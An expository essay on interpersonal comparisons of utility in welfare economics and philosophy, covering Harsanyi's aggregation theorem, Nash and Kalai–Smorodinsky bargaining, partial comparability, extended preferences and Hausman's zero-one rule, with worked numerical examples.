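Voters can instead give each option a grade, such as "good" or "poor", and the group can rank the options by their median grades. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed that this method can satisfy Arrow's conditions without any cardinal information, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem didn't cover grading. But the method depends on people using the grades in the same way, which is in effect a level comparison. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if one person's "good" might be another's "poor", the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

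How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. A club electing a treasurer may want a procedure that everyone accepts, whether or not it accounts for how much each member cares. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives Sen's view that a planner who wants to know which policy is better for people may need more information than rankings provide, including comparisons of welfare.

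### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, approached the problem through gambles. His aggregation theorem concerns a group whose members have one given set of preferences, so he doesn't need a condition like independence of irrelevant alternatives to connect the group's rankings under different sets of preferences. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the three assumptions. Each member's preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The group's preferences satisfy them too. And if every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, with a strict preference if any member has one. It follows that the group ranks gambles by the expected value of

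W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x),

where each u is a member's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function and each a is a positive weight.

To see why, suppose the group consists of Ann and Ben. Because the group satisfies the axioms, it has a utility function W. If two gambles give Ann the same expected utility, and also give Ben the same expected utility, both are indifferent between them, so the group must be too. W therefore depends only on Ann's and Ben's expected utilities, and we can write it as F(u_Ann, u_Ben). If a coin toss decides between two gambles, its expected utility lies halfway between theirs for Ann, for Ben and for the group. So F's value at the midpoint between any two pairs of utilities must be halfway between its values at those pairs, and the same reasoning applies to other odds. This rules out any curvature, so F must have the form c + a·u_Ann + b·u_Ben, and dropping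 the constant c changes no ranking. If there are two gambles between which Ben is indifferent and Ann is not, the group must prefer the one Ann prefers, so a is positive. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that b is positive.

The assumptions are stronger than they look. Suppose Ann's and Ben's utilities are comparable, and that one policy gives each of them 0.5 for certain while another gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, depending on a coin toss. Each has an expected utility of 0.5 under either policy, so the Pareto condition for gambles requires the group to be indifferent, even though the second policy is certain to leave one of them much worse off than the other. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to reject this condition. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned the other assumption, that a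 group's preferences should satisfy the expected utility axioms. A hospital that has one kidney and is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben might reasonably prefer to toss a coin, but the axioms require it to be indifferent between tossing the coin and simply choosing one of them.

Even if we grant the three assumptions, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, because every choice of positive weights gives a group ranking that satisfies them. Ann and Ben's earlier choice between a and b therefore remains undecided, since some weights favour a and others favour b. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because doubling Ben's numbers and halving his weight leaves W unchanged. A group can always absorb the weights into the utility scales and write W as a plain sum, so its claim to count everyone equally has no definite meaning until it fixes the scales. Harsanyi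 went on to compare utilities by imagining an exchange of places, and other writers set the weights by rescaling every utility function according to a common rule.

A group that obeys the theorem therefore has a rate of exchange between its members' utilities, even if it has never thought about one. An observer could work out the rate from the group's choices, just as a questioner works out Carla's utility for coffee from her choices. But the rate would show only how the group trades Ann's preferences off against Ben's. Another group whose members had the same preferences could use a different rate without making a mistake.

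### Is it a sum of welfare?

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. Sen objected in the 1970s that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of welfare, and John Weymark later developed the objection formally. His chapter *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark 2012, first published in 1991) describes Harsanyi's results as axiomatisations of "weighted utilitarian" rules, and the quotation marks are Weymark's.

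Suppose, as in the earlier square-root example, that everyone's welfare is comparable and that each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. Raising Ann's welfare from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum of utilities, and so does raising Ben's from 1 to 4, because his utility rises from 1 to 2. A group that maximises the sum of utilities is therefore indifferent between giving one unit of welfare to Ann and giving three to Ben, who is already better off. A utilitarian would help Ben, because he would gain more welfare. The group satisfies every assumption of Harsanyi's theorem, but it gives priority to people with less welfare.

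Harsanyi replied that anyone who chose policies by such a sum while refusing to call its terms welfare would be disguising his utilitarianism. Greaves thinks that Harsanyi failed to grasp Sen's point, but had good reason not to. She tentatively holds that words such as "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory. People could say that one life was better for someone than another, but their usage did not settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Several scales fitted what they said, and Harsanyi chose one of them. If so, he did not confuse utility with some other quantity that earlier utilitarians clearly had in mind, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word.

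Her reply is weaker against someone who has an independent way to measure welfare. For example, if Ng is right that pleasure comes in smallest perceptible increments, we can ask whether a person's utility rises by the same amount with each increment, and it might not. Other defenders of Harsanyi, including Broome and Mathias Risse, appeal to the formal theory of measurement. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that their proposal uses a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds it inadequate on normative grounds.

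Greaves accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi established only a weighted form of utilitarianism. The missing weights are the greater obstacle to comparing how well people's preferences are fulfilled, because that comparison need not assume that utility measures welfare.

### Bargaining

John Nash proposed a way to choose among Pareto optimal outcomes without weights. Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a house and must agree how to use it. They can make it a music room for Ann, share it, or make it a workshop for Ben. These plans are worth 40, 30 and 0 on Ann's scale, and 0, 5 and 10 on Ben's. They can also agree to choose between plans by lot. If they fail to agree, the house stays locked. This outcome, called the disagreement point, is worth 0 to each of them.

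The Nash solution, which he published in 1950, is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point:

(u_Ann − d_Ann) × (u_Ben − d_Ben).

Sharing the house gives 30 × 5 = 150. The other two plans each give 0, and no gamble among the three gives more than 150, so Ann and Ben share. Nash derived the formula from four conditions. The chosen agreement must be Pareto optimal. Parties in symmetrical positions must gain equally. Rescaling either party's utilities must not change the chosen agreement. Removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen must not change it either.

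Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last condition in 1975. They required that Ben not end up with less when new agreements let him get more at every level of utility for Ann, without raising the most that Ann could get. Their solution gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as high as possible. Ann could gain at most 40 and Ben at most 10. An 80 per cent chance of sharing and a 20 per cent chance of the workshop gives Ann 24 and Ben 6, which is 60 per cent of the maximum for each. The product of their gains is 144, slightly below the 150 in Nash's solution.

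Multiplying Ben's numbers by 10 makes the plans worth 0, 50 and 100 to him. Every product rises tenfold, to 1,500 for sharing and 1,440 for the gamble, so sharing still comes first. The gamble gives Ben 60 out of 100, which is still 60 per cent. Adding a constant to his numbers would raise the disagreement point by the same amount and leave his gains unchanged. But multiplying them by 10 would make a chooser who added up the utilities switch from the music room to the workshop.

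The disagreement point, however, has a large effect. If Ann can destroy Ben's tools without losing anything herself, and will do so if the talks fail, then on Ben's original numbers failure would leave him at −20. The product of gains is now 30 × 25 = 750 for sharing and 40 × 20 = 800 for the music room, so the Nash solution gives Ann the whole house. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes an 80 per cent chance of sharing and a 20 per cent chance of the music room. This gives Ann 32 of a possible 40 and leaves Ben at 4, a gain of 24 out of a possible 30. The threat improves Ann's result under both rules, even though she never has to carry it out.

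One could ignore threats and take the locked house as the starting point. That seems fairer, but nothing in Ann's or Ben's preferences justifies it, and many collective decisions have no obvious starting point. When a country chooses a climate policy, for example, it is unclear whether the alternative to agreement is the present policy, no policy, or whatever the strongest party would impose.

Parties may also disagree about which rule to follow. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) consider two companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them. In one of their games, the systems can coordinate on payoffs of 4 and 1 or of 2 and 2, and they get nothing otherwise. The first agreement has the larger sum, the second is better for the worse-off player, and a fair coin toss between them maximises the product of the players'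 expected payoffs. Systems that follow different rules can fail to agree.

The same paper describes payoffs of 1 and 11 as unreasonable when 15 and 10 are available, because no impartial rule would favour them. For the sum, that is true only if the players' units are comparable. If we multiply the second player's payoffs by 20, the sums become 221 and 215, so the sum now favours the first agreement. The product favours the second agreement on every scale. So a bargaining rule can partly support the intuition without comparing the players' gains, but the thought that the second player is asking the first to give up a great deal for a very small gain does compare them.

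### A range of weights

So far the choice has been between exact comparisons and none. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that earlier writers had considered only these two extremes, and developed the ground between them. Suppose we cannot say exactly what weight each person's utility should have, but can rule some weights out. We can then call x at least as good as y if

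a₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + … + aₙ[uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)] ≥ 0

for every set of weights that remains. If we rule out no positive weights, x passes this test only when nobody prefers y, and we are back with the Pareto criterion. If we rule out all sets of weights but one, we can rank every pair of options. With a range of weights in between, we can rank more pairs than the Pareto criterion can, though usually not all of them.

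In the dispute over the house, give each unit on Ann's scale a weight of 1 and each unit on Ben's original scale a weight of λ. The weighted totals are 40 for the music room, 30 + 5λ for sharing, and 10λ for the workshop. The music room is best if λ is below 2, sharing is best between 2 and 6, and the workshop is best above 6. All three are Pareto optimal, so we cannot exclude any of them without comparing Ann's utility with Ben's. If we can say only that λ lies between 0.1 and 5, we can exclude the workshop, even though the highest possible weight is fifty times the lowest. If we can narrow the range to between 3 and 5, sharing is the only choice left.

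A much wider range of weights is enough when the stakes are lopsided. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's question whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. If Nero gained one unit on his scale and half a million other Romans each lost one unit on their own scales, the fire increases the weighted total only if Nero's unit has more than 500,000 times the average weight of theirs. Someone who assumes only that no person's unit has more than a thousand times the weight of another's, which is Jevons's thousandfold difference, can still condemn the fire, because the losses then outweigh the gain by at least 500 to 1.

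Other economists have varied the method. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, lets a person's weight change from one social state to another, so that people have more say in decisions they feel more strongly about, relative to some norm. Pivato's own model starts from rough level comparisons. He describes a person by a psychological state, which includes her desires and beliefs, and a physical state, which includes her health and wealth. He then ranks combinations of the two but leaves many pairs unranked. If Zara is healthy and safe while Juan is in a concentration camp, Zara is better off. If their circumstances are similar, it may be impossible to say who is better off. The model in Pivato's 2009 paper requires only that, for any condition one person might be in, some condition would be at least as good for another person and some condition would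 be at least as bad. Pairs may be unranked because we don't know who is better off or because there is no fact about who is. Pivato shows that even weak assumptions of this kind can reduce the Pareto optimal outcomes to a fairly small set.

Pivato's case for making any interpersonal comparisons rests partly on how people plan their own lives. Someone considering psychotherapy or a university education has to compare her present life with that of a future self who will want different things. People also remember being happier or less happy when their tastes were different. Pivato infers that if we can compare these psychologically different selves, we can probably compare at least some different people. The inference has some force, but memory and anticipation connect a person to her own past and future selves, not to strangers. She may also misjudge how happy she was in the past.

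Sen and Pivato show that a decision may need very little comparison of utilities. A committed sceptic will still reject even a very wide range of weights, because saying that Nero's unit counts for at most a thousand times as much as a Roman's already compares the two.

### What is lost without any comparison

Suppose Ben repairs furniture for a living and will be destitute without the workshop, while Ann only wants somewhere to play the piano at weekends. His utilities for the three plans could still be 0, 5 and 10, and hers 40, 30 and 0. The numbers could be the same if Ann faced destitution and Ben had a hobby. Utilities of 0, 5 and 10 show only that sharing is halfway, for Ben, between the music room and the workshop. With the house locked as the disagreement point, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are therefore the same in both cases, and an arbitrator who thought destitution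 should matter could not use either rule to take it into account. She also could not tell whether a plan gave Ann and Ben equal gains, or whether it favoured whichever of them was worse off.

The same is true of public decisions. Pivato's examples include moving wealth from the extremely rich to the extremely poor, and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. Each policy makes somebody worse off, so neither is a Pareto improvement. An official who refused to compare utilities could report that the rich object to the transfer and the poor want it, but she could not say that the poor would gain more than the rich would lose.

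## Comparison by imagining oneself in another's place

An official deciding on the transfer might ask herself whether she would rather be a rich person who has paid the tax or a poor person who has gone without the money. Her answer would be an extended preference, a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another, with each person's tastes included. If she hates opera, for example, she should consider a rich man's evening at the opera by asking whether she would like to be someone who loves opera and is there, not whether she would enjoy it with her own tastes. Arrow called comparisons of this kind judgements of extended sympathy, and Harsanyi built his account of interpersonal comparison on them.

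### From one ranking to a common scale

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) uses the example of Makena, who prefers meat to fish, and Laurence, who prefers fish to meat. Each preference concerns only that person's own dinner, so we can't use them to compare Makena's well-being with Laurence's. But a third person, say Carla, can rank all four combinations of person and dinner. Suppose she would most like to be Laurence eating fish and least like to be Laurence eating meat, which disgusts him. If we assign these the numbers 1 and 0, gambles between them fix her numbers for being Makena eating meat and being Makena eating fish, just as gambles between tea and milk fixed her number for coffee.

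| Alternative, tastes included | Carla's utility |
|---|---|
| Being Laurence and eating fish | 1 |
| Being Makena and eating meat | 0.7 |
| Being Makena and eating fish | 0.6 |
| Being Laurence and eating meat | 0 |

The table gives level comparisons directly. Makena eating fish (0.6) is better off than Laurence eating meat (0). The table also gives unit comparisons. If both switch from meat to fish, Laurence gains 1 and Makena loses 0.1, so his gain is ten times her loss. All four numbers belong to one utility function, so any change of scale applies to both people's numbers and the ratio stays at ten.

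Suppose Carla also accepts Makena's and Laurence's own preferences about their own lives, including their preferences among gambles. Her numbers for Makena's dinners then represent the same preferences as Makena's own utility function, and can differ from it only by a positive affine transformation. The same is true of Laurence:

v(Makena, x) = a₁ + b₁ · u₁(x)

v(Laurence, x) = a₂ + b₂ · u₂(x)

Carla can learn u₁ and u₂ by watching what Makena and Laurence choose. Their own preferences don't determine the a's and b's, which come from her extended preferences. If each person's own scale runs from 0 for the worse dinner to 1 for the better, a₁ is 0.6, b₁ is 0.1, a₂ is 0 and b₂ is 1. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, notes that Harsanyi used the term "conversion ratios" for the factors that convert everyone's utilities into a common unit.

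Harsanyi also used extended preferences to model moral judgement, by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being any member of society. If Carla is the observer, fish for both has an expected utility of 0.8 and meat for both has 0.35, so she would serve fish. This settles the weights that his aggregation theorem left open, but the weights depend on Carla's preferences. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, notes that the familiar doubt about whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure welfare also applies to extended utilities.

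### Preferring to be someone else

Carla may not be able to have these preferences. Adler describes Sue Dean, born in 1980, who has to compare a life Cleopatra might have led with one Shakespeare might have led. On a plausible view, nobody born in 1980 could have been born in the first century BC or have written *Hamlet*. If Sue has to rank a world in which Sue Dean is Cleopatra against one in which Sue Dean is Shakespeare, she is ranking two impossibilities. She could leave out whatever is impossible for her, but that would include writing *Hamlet*, which may be a large part of what made Shakespeare's life good.

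Greaves and Lederman answer with two cases from the philosophy of belief. John Perry notices that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar, but he straightens the sack in his cart only when he realises that he himself is spilling it. David Lewis's madman Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume and still believe that he himself is Hume. So a belief about who one is differs from a belief that two named people are identical, and a preference about who to be can likewise differ from a preference that two named people be identical.

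Philosophers represent such attitudes with centred worlds. A centred world is a pair (w, i), where w is a possible world and i is an individual in it. Carla ranks (w, Laurence) above (w′, Makena). Nobody in either world is identical to somebody else. An ordinary preference is a special case in which the individual stays the same and only the world changes.

Adler had considered a similar proposal and objected that Sue, who knows who she is, can only treat "I am Cleopatra" as fiction. People want different things from fiction than from life. Sue might prefer a story about a drug addict who dies in a street fight at 50, just after resolving to recover, to one about a contented accountant who dies at 80, but she would rather live the accountant's life. Greaves and Lederman point out that someone who knows she will stay sick can still prefer to be cured. That seems a good reply, because her preference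 is still about her own life and not about a story.

### Would everyone agree?

If Carla's extended preferences differ from other people's, her table records only her own view of Makena and Laurence. Harsanyi argued that extended preferences don't really differ. One person may prefer an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, while another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. He held that they seem to disagree only because the descriptions of the two lives leave out the genes, upbringing and other causes that produced each taste. Because psychological laws connect such causes to preferences, he thought, both people would rank the two lives the same way once the descriptions included the causes.

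Greaves and Lederman reply with an example of Broome's. Olga values understanding more than high earnings and would rather be an academic, while Neil values high earnings more and would rather be a banker. Suppose the description of the banker's life also includes an upbringing that makes people love money. Olga can understand exactly how that upbringing would have given her Neil's values and still not want a life of earning money and loving it. The fuller description gives her more information about that life, but she still ranks lives by the values her own upbringing gave her.

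The objection defeats the argument if it is about preferences. Greaves and Lederman acknowledge that Harsanyi sometimes wrote as if he meant felt satisfaction instead. If psychological laws determined how much satisfaction each life contains, two well-informed people might well agree about the amounts. But they would then be comparing states of mind, and Jevons's doubts about comparing feelings would apply again. Broome (1998) concludes in *Extended preferences* that anyone who thinks all information about people's well-being comes from their preferences must give up interpersonal comparisons. He takes this as a reason to reject that view of well-being.

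In *Natural Justice* (2005), the economist Ken Binmore gives another reason why people might agree. He calls extended preferences empathetic preferences, and thinks people need them to settle everyday questions of fairness. Two people, Adam and Eve, settle such a question by asking what they would agree to if neither knew who would be Adam and who would be Eve. To answer, each has to weigh a gain in Adam's position against a gain in Eve's, and so needs a rate of exchange between their utilities. Social evolution shapes these rates as people imitate those who do well. The rates stop changing when nobody could do better by acting on a different one, and Binmore expects the members of a society to end up with the same rate.

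This explanation doesn't require Olga and Neil to reason their way to agreement, and it fits the fact that people who share a culture often find such comparisons easy. But the rate it explains is a convention, like the one Narens and Skyrms's couple reach by talking. In Binmore's model, the rate also depends on bargaining power. Given enough time, the rates adjust until a supposedly fair agreement gives Adam and Eve what they would have got by bargaining openly. If Eve's bargaining position weakens, the common rate can change even though her preferences haven't, so it is hard to treat the rate as a measure of how well those preferences are fulfilled.

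### Sympathy and belief

Adler's second objection to Harsanyi is that a preference between positions can rest on reasons other than one's own well-being. Suppose five people have incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. A strictly impartial spectator, who gives her own interests no special weight, is indifferent between having the lowest income and the highest, because the distribution is the same either way. But the poorest person is still worse off than the richest, at least if both want more money. Similarly, someone who believes that wrongdoers ought to suffer may prefer being a wrongdoer who goes to prison to being one who escapes.

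Adler's remedy is to replace empathy, which takes up another person's point of view, with sympathy, which is concern for that person. To compare two outcomes for Cleopatra, Sue asks which she prefers when she cares only about Cleopatra. She might prefer, for Cleopatra's sake, that Cleopatra die of a snakebite after losing the battle of Actium rather than be imprisoned by the Romans for life. Sue doesn't have to imagine ruling Egypt, and her views about justice or drama don't affect the answer. But sympathy can be paternalistic, since Sue may care more about Cleopatra's health than Cleopatra does. Adler offers another version of his theory for readers who think each person's own self-interested preferences should be decisive.

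Sympathy doesn't extend so easily to comparisons between people, because Sue can't care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at once. Adler relies on her judgement instead, and counts her as having an extended preference for Cleopatra's life if she judges that Cleopatra is better off. He admits that this explains facts about well-being by people's beliefs about well-being, but he doesn't think the circularity is vicious. One familiar view of colour is circular in the same way, since on that view an object is red if it looks red to normal observers.

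Whatever its merits as a theory of well-being, the proposal no longer derives comparisons from preferences, and Greaves and Lederman say that it abandons the original aim. The philosopher Daniel Hausman had already identified the underlying difficulty in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), where he asks whose preference is supposed to rank Ira's life in one state above Jill's life in another. It can't be just anyone's, because whether Ira is better off than Jill doesn't depend on what a bystander likes. The bystander might prefer Jill's life because it is noble, even if Jill gets much less of what she wants than Ira does.

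Suppose instead that Carla prefers Ira's life because she believes that he is better off, and that her preference would change if her belief did. She couldn't then justify the belief by saying that she would rather be Ira, because she formed that preference on the basis of the belief. An observer may be able to infer her belief from her preference, but the preference can't be what makes the belief true.

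Hausman also considers the reply that Carla should set her own preferences aside, adopt Ira's and ask how well they would be satisfied, then do the same with Jill's. But she would still have to compare the two answers. Psychology can provide rough laws about which circumstances produce which preferences, but not a law that takes a person's ranking and the state of the world and gives the amount of satisfaction on a scale common to everyone. Such a law couldn't be tested, because there is no independent measure of that amount. Feelings can't provide one, because a person's preference can be satisfied without her feeling anything. Hausman thinks the only defensible comparison uses each person's position between the top and bottom of his or her own scale.

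### Combining different people's rankings

One could try to avoid choosing whose preference counts by counting everyone's. Adler suggests a Pooling Rule, on which one life is at least as good as another if and only if every spectator ranks it at least as high. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, object that this leaves almost every pair of lives incomparable. If even one person's rational and fully informed preferences treat education as a curse, then a life with more education is neither better than nor equally as good as an otherwise similar life with less. In a country of any size, someone will probably object to almost any comparison. Adler's reply is that if facts about well-being consist in agreement among spectators, there should be no fact where they disagree. That is easier to accept about Olga and Neil than about cases where most people have no doubt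 who is better off.

A less demanding rule is hard to find, for reasons related to Arrow's theorem. Greaves and Lederman consider rules that respect unanimous preferences, treat all spectators alike, and compare two lives only by how people rank those two. The rules need not rank every pair of lives, and only their strict rankings must be transitive. If people's rational preferences can vary widely enough over some set of lives, any such rule is what Greaves and Lederman call "spineless", meaning that it gives every individual a veto over every comparison within that set.

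Using utilities instead of rankings doesn't help if the rule must still compare lives two at a time, just as cardinal utilities alone did not avoid Arrow's theorem. Each spectator has a scale that covers everybody's life, but nothing relates one spectator's scale to another's, so the problem of comparing utilities recurs with extended utilities.

Greaves and Lederman recommend that supporters of extended preferences let a comparison of two lives also depend on how people rank other lives. The Borda count is one rule that does this. But whether Olga is better off than Neil could then depend on which other lives are on the list. Coakley's example of the king and the peasant showed how badly the selection of options can distort such a count.

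### Respecting people's own preferences

A good rule for combining rankings would still have to agree with each person's preferences about her own life. Otherwise it could rank fish as better for Makena although she prefers meat, and it would no longer explain her well-being by her own preferences. Greaves and Lederman's other paper gives a general argument that this requirement can conflict with unanimity. The argument applies to Olga and Neil if we suppose Olga would be the more successful banker and Neil the more successful academic.

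Both of them would rather be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker, and both would rather be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic. But Olga still prefers the academic life for herself, and Neil still prefers banking for himself. If well-being follows each person's own preferences about his or her own life, and also follows preferences that the two of them share, then:

- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
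- Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because both agree.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
- Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because both agree.

This is a circle, although neither person's own preferences are circular. Olga's ranking, from best to worst, is Neil as an academic, herself as an academic, herself as a banker, and Neil as a banker. Neil's ranking is Olga as a banker, himself as a banker, himself as an academic, and Olga as an academic.

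The circle arises because Olga would rather be an academic even in Neil's place and with Neil's tastes. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance rules this out by requiring everybody's extended preferences to agree with Neil's about Neil's own life, as Carla's agreed with Makena's and Laurence's about theirs. Harsanyi defended the principle as a form of consumers' sovereignty, but one can respect someone's right to choose without sharing her preference. A man may think Petra should order whatever she likes and still prefer, if he were Petra, to eat the fish. Olga can be consistent and informed about both careers without caring about satisfying a banker's tastes.

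One could make acceptance a requirement of rationality by holding that a rational, fully informed person never prefers a life she knows to be worse. Since Neil's preferences determine which career is better for Neil, Olga would have to accept them. But she could still disagree with Neil about whether her life is better than his. If their disagreement is rational, neither life can be better, and the two can't be equally good either. The result is the same widespread incomparability that the Pooling Rule produced.

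To remove the disagreement, one could require that rational preferences match the facts about well-being exactly. Everyone would then have the same extended preferences, as Harsanyi wanted. But this is circular, because those facts are supposed to come from rational preferences, and a preference would now count as rational only if it matched the facts. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because a rational person believes it, and that a rational person is one who believes the truths of mathematics. The preferences Robert would have if he were fully rational could also depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he has no concern for her, because they would have to agree with hers.

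They conclude that extended preferences make sense but can't be used to defend the theory that well-being consists in having one's preferences satisfied. On their argument, Carla's table still records how she compares Makena with Laurence. Someone who also accepted a list of things that make lives good could use the table to apply that list, but the comparison would then be based on the list.

### Wants that nobody can imagine

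Suppose a creature senses magnetic fields and cares only about their shapes. It will risk its life to replace one shape with another. Its choices among gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so an observer could work out its utility function and might find that its present surroundings lie 0.6 of the way from its worst outcome to its best. To compare the creature with Ben in his workshop, Carla also needs values of a and b for the creature. She was supposed to find these by imagining its life from the inside, but no human can see what is attractive about the shapes.

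The difficulty arises even between humans. Adler thinks that Sue may hardly be able to imagine being a man, even though nothing about her makes it impossible, and that she would then be unable to form a stable preference about Shakespeare's life. She would have almost no basis for imagining being the magnetic creature. The notation of centred worlds still applies, since the creature and its possible world form a pair that Carla can put anywhere in her ranking. But Greaves and Lederman grant that an extended preference is suitably informed only if the person who has it adequately grasps what the alternatives are like, so Carla's preference would be intelligible but not suitably informed.

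Gandjour distinguishes two accounts of how people understand other minds. On one, they simulate the other person's beliefs and desires in their own minds. On the other, they apply a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to behaviour, so Carla might not need imagination. Such a theory could predict everything a creature does, even if nobody could simulate its wants. But it would only give Carla the creature's own utility function, which she already has. She would still need Hausman's missing law, which would take her from preferences and circumstances to a common measure.

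The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, whom Gandjour quotes, hold that a person can sympathise with someone because of that individual's objective situation, without any belief about its state of mind. Carla might therefore want the creature to have the fields it prefers, and she could use its own ranking to say which outcomes are better for it. But Adler's method also requires her to judge whether it is better off than Ben, and her concern for the creature gives her no basis for that judgement. If she honestly declines to make it, the Pooling Rule counts the two as incomparable, whatever anyone else thinks.

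Binmore's explanation requires a shared social history, which humans and the creature don't have. A common rate of exchange might evolve if they dealt with each other for long enough, but it would reflect what each side could get from the other. Carla could also guess that the creature's frantic movements near a field it dislikes are a sign of something like human distress. She would then rely on Harsanyi's rule that similar behaviour indicates similar utility, and imagining herself in the creature's place would add no evidence.

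## Comparing how fully preferences are satisfied

Carla had no way to find a rate of exchange between the magnetic creature's scale and Ben's. But she could still compare how fully their preferences were satisfied, without imagining what it is like to sense magnetic fields. The creature's choices had already shown that its surroundings lie 0.6 of the way from its worst outcome to its best. If Ben's situation lies only 0.4 of the way from his worst outcome to his best, then in one sense the creature is closer to having what it wants than he is.

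### A position on one's own scale

The degree of fulfilment of an outcome x is

D(x) = [u(x) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)].

D(x) is the same on every scale that represents the agent's preferences, as it was for vanilla ice cream, because an added constant drops out of both differences and a multiplier cancels. D is what *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) calls the normalised utility function, the version of a utility function that runs from 0 to 1.

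We can also find D from choices among gambles, as with the 0.6 for Carla's coffee. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla 2009) does this for a man called John, using gambles between his best and worst possible outcomes, and calls the result his degree of preference satisfaction.

The formula needs a best and a worst outcome. Suppose a miser's utility rises by the same amount with every extra pound, without limit, so he has no best outcome. If we treated £10,000 as his best outcome, having £1,000 would put him at 0.1, but if we chose £1 million instead, the same £1,000 would put him at 0.001. However rich he is, we can bring him as close to 0 as we like by choosing a larger sum. If an agent's utility approaches an upper limit without reaching it, we can use the limit in place of the best outcome, although the agent is then never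 fully satisfied. The formula also fails for an agent that is indifferent to everything, because its best and worst outcomes have the same utility and the result is 0/0.

### Hausman's argument

Hausman argued in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that this is the only correct way to compare how fully two people's preferences are satisfied. Vasco Grilo posted a summary of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, which a language model wrote and Hausman called accurate. In the summary, a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers, whatever she feels about it, and utility is only an index of where an outcome lies in her ranking. The argument about Ira and Jill then goes like this:

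1. How fully Jill's preferences are satisfied depends only on where the actual outcome lies in her ranking.
2. If the rankings are merely ordinal, nothing makes a position in the middle of Jill's higher or lower than a position in the middle of Ira's.
3. If the rankings are cardinal but unbounded, nothing does so either.
4. If they are cardinal and bounded, each outcome lies some definite fraction of the way from the bottom to the top.
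5. Two people at the top of their rankings are equally satisfied, and so are two people at the bottom.
6. So the correct method is to assign 1 to everybody's top and 0 to everybody's bottom, and compare the fractions. Economists call this the zero-one rule.

In support of step 2, suppose Jill gets coffee, which she ranks below tea and above milk. How far up her ranking she is depends on how we count outcomes. With only these three, she is halfway up. If we count tea with sugar and tea without it as separate outcomes, two outcomes lie above coffee and one below. If we count gambles as outcomes too, infinitely many lie on each side. Hausman adds that such a count would have no moral importance even if it worked, because it would depend on how many alternatives Jill can imagine. An ordinal ranking shows only that someone at the top is better satisfied than someone in the middle, who is better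 satisfied than someone at the bottom. Hausman therefore thinks Robbins was right to reject most comparisons of ordinal utility, though not on the ground that nobody can see into another person's mind.

An unbounded cardinal scale defines distances between outcomes, but the distance above and below any outcome is infinite for both Ira and Jill. A bounded scale avoids this problem. Most of the dispute is about step 5. Hausman says that if Ira and Jill are both at the bottom, neither has any preference satisfaction, so neither can have less than the other. Someone who insists that Jill's bottom is lower must be thinking of something else, such as how miserable she is.

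Sevilla reaches the same result with a different argument, that if information about what people would choose is enough to compare them, nothing distinguishes John at his best outcome from anyone else at theirs. This argument is open to Davidson's reply to Harsanyi that a lack of evidence for a difference is not evidence of equality. Hausman avoids that reply because he denies that there is any hidden quantity that could differ between people.

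He also imagines that Jill's preferences change. Suppose she and Ira are both at the top of their own preference rankings, and someone claims that she is better satisfied than he is. Her preferences then become identical to his, and she remains at the top. She is as satisfied as before, since she still has everything she wants. But she now has the same ranking as Ira and the same position in it, so she must be exactly as satisfied as he is, and so less satisfied than before. We can avoid the contradiction by saying that they were equally satisfied all along.

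A critic could also avoid this conclusion by denying that Jill is as satisfied as before. If getting everything one wants can give a person more satisfaction with some wants than with others, the critic can say that Jill's satisfaction fell when her wants changed. The example shows what follows from step 5 but is unlikely to convince someone who already rejects that step.

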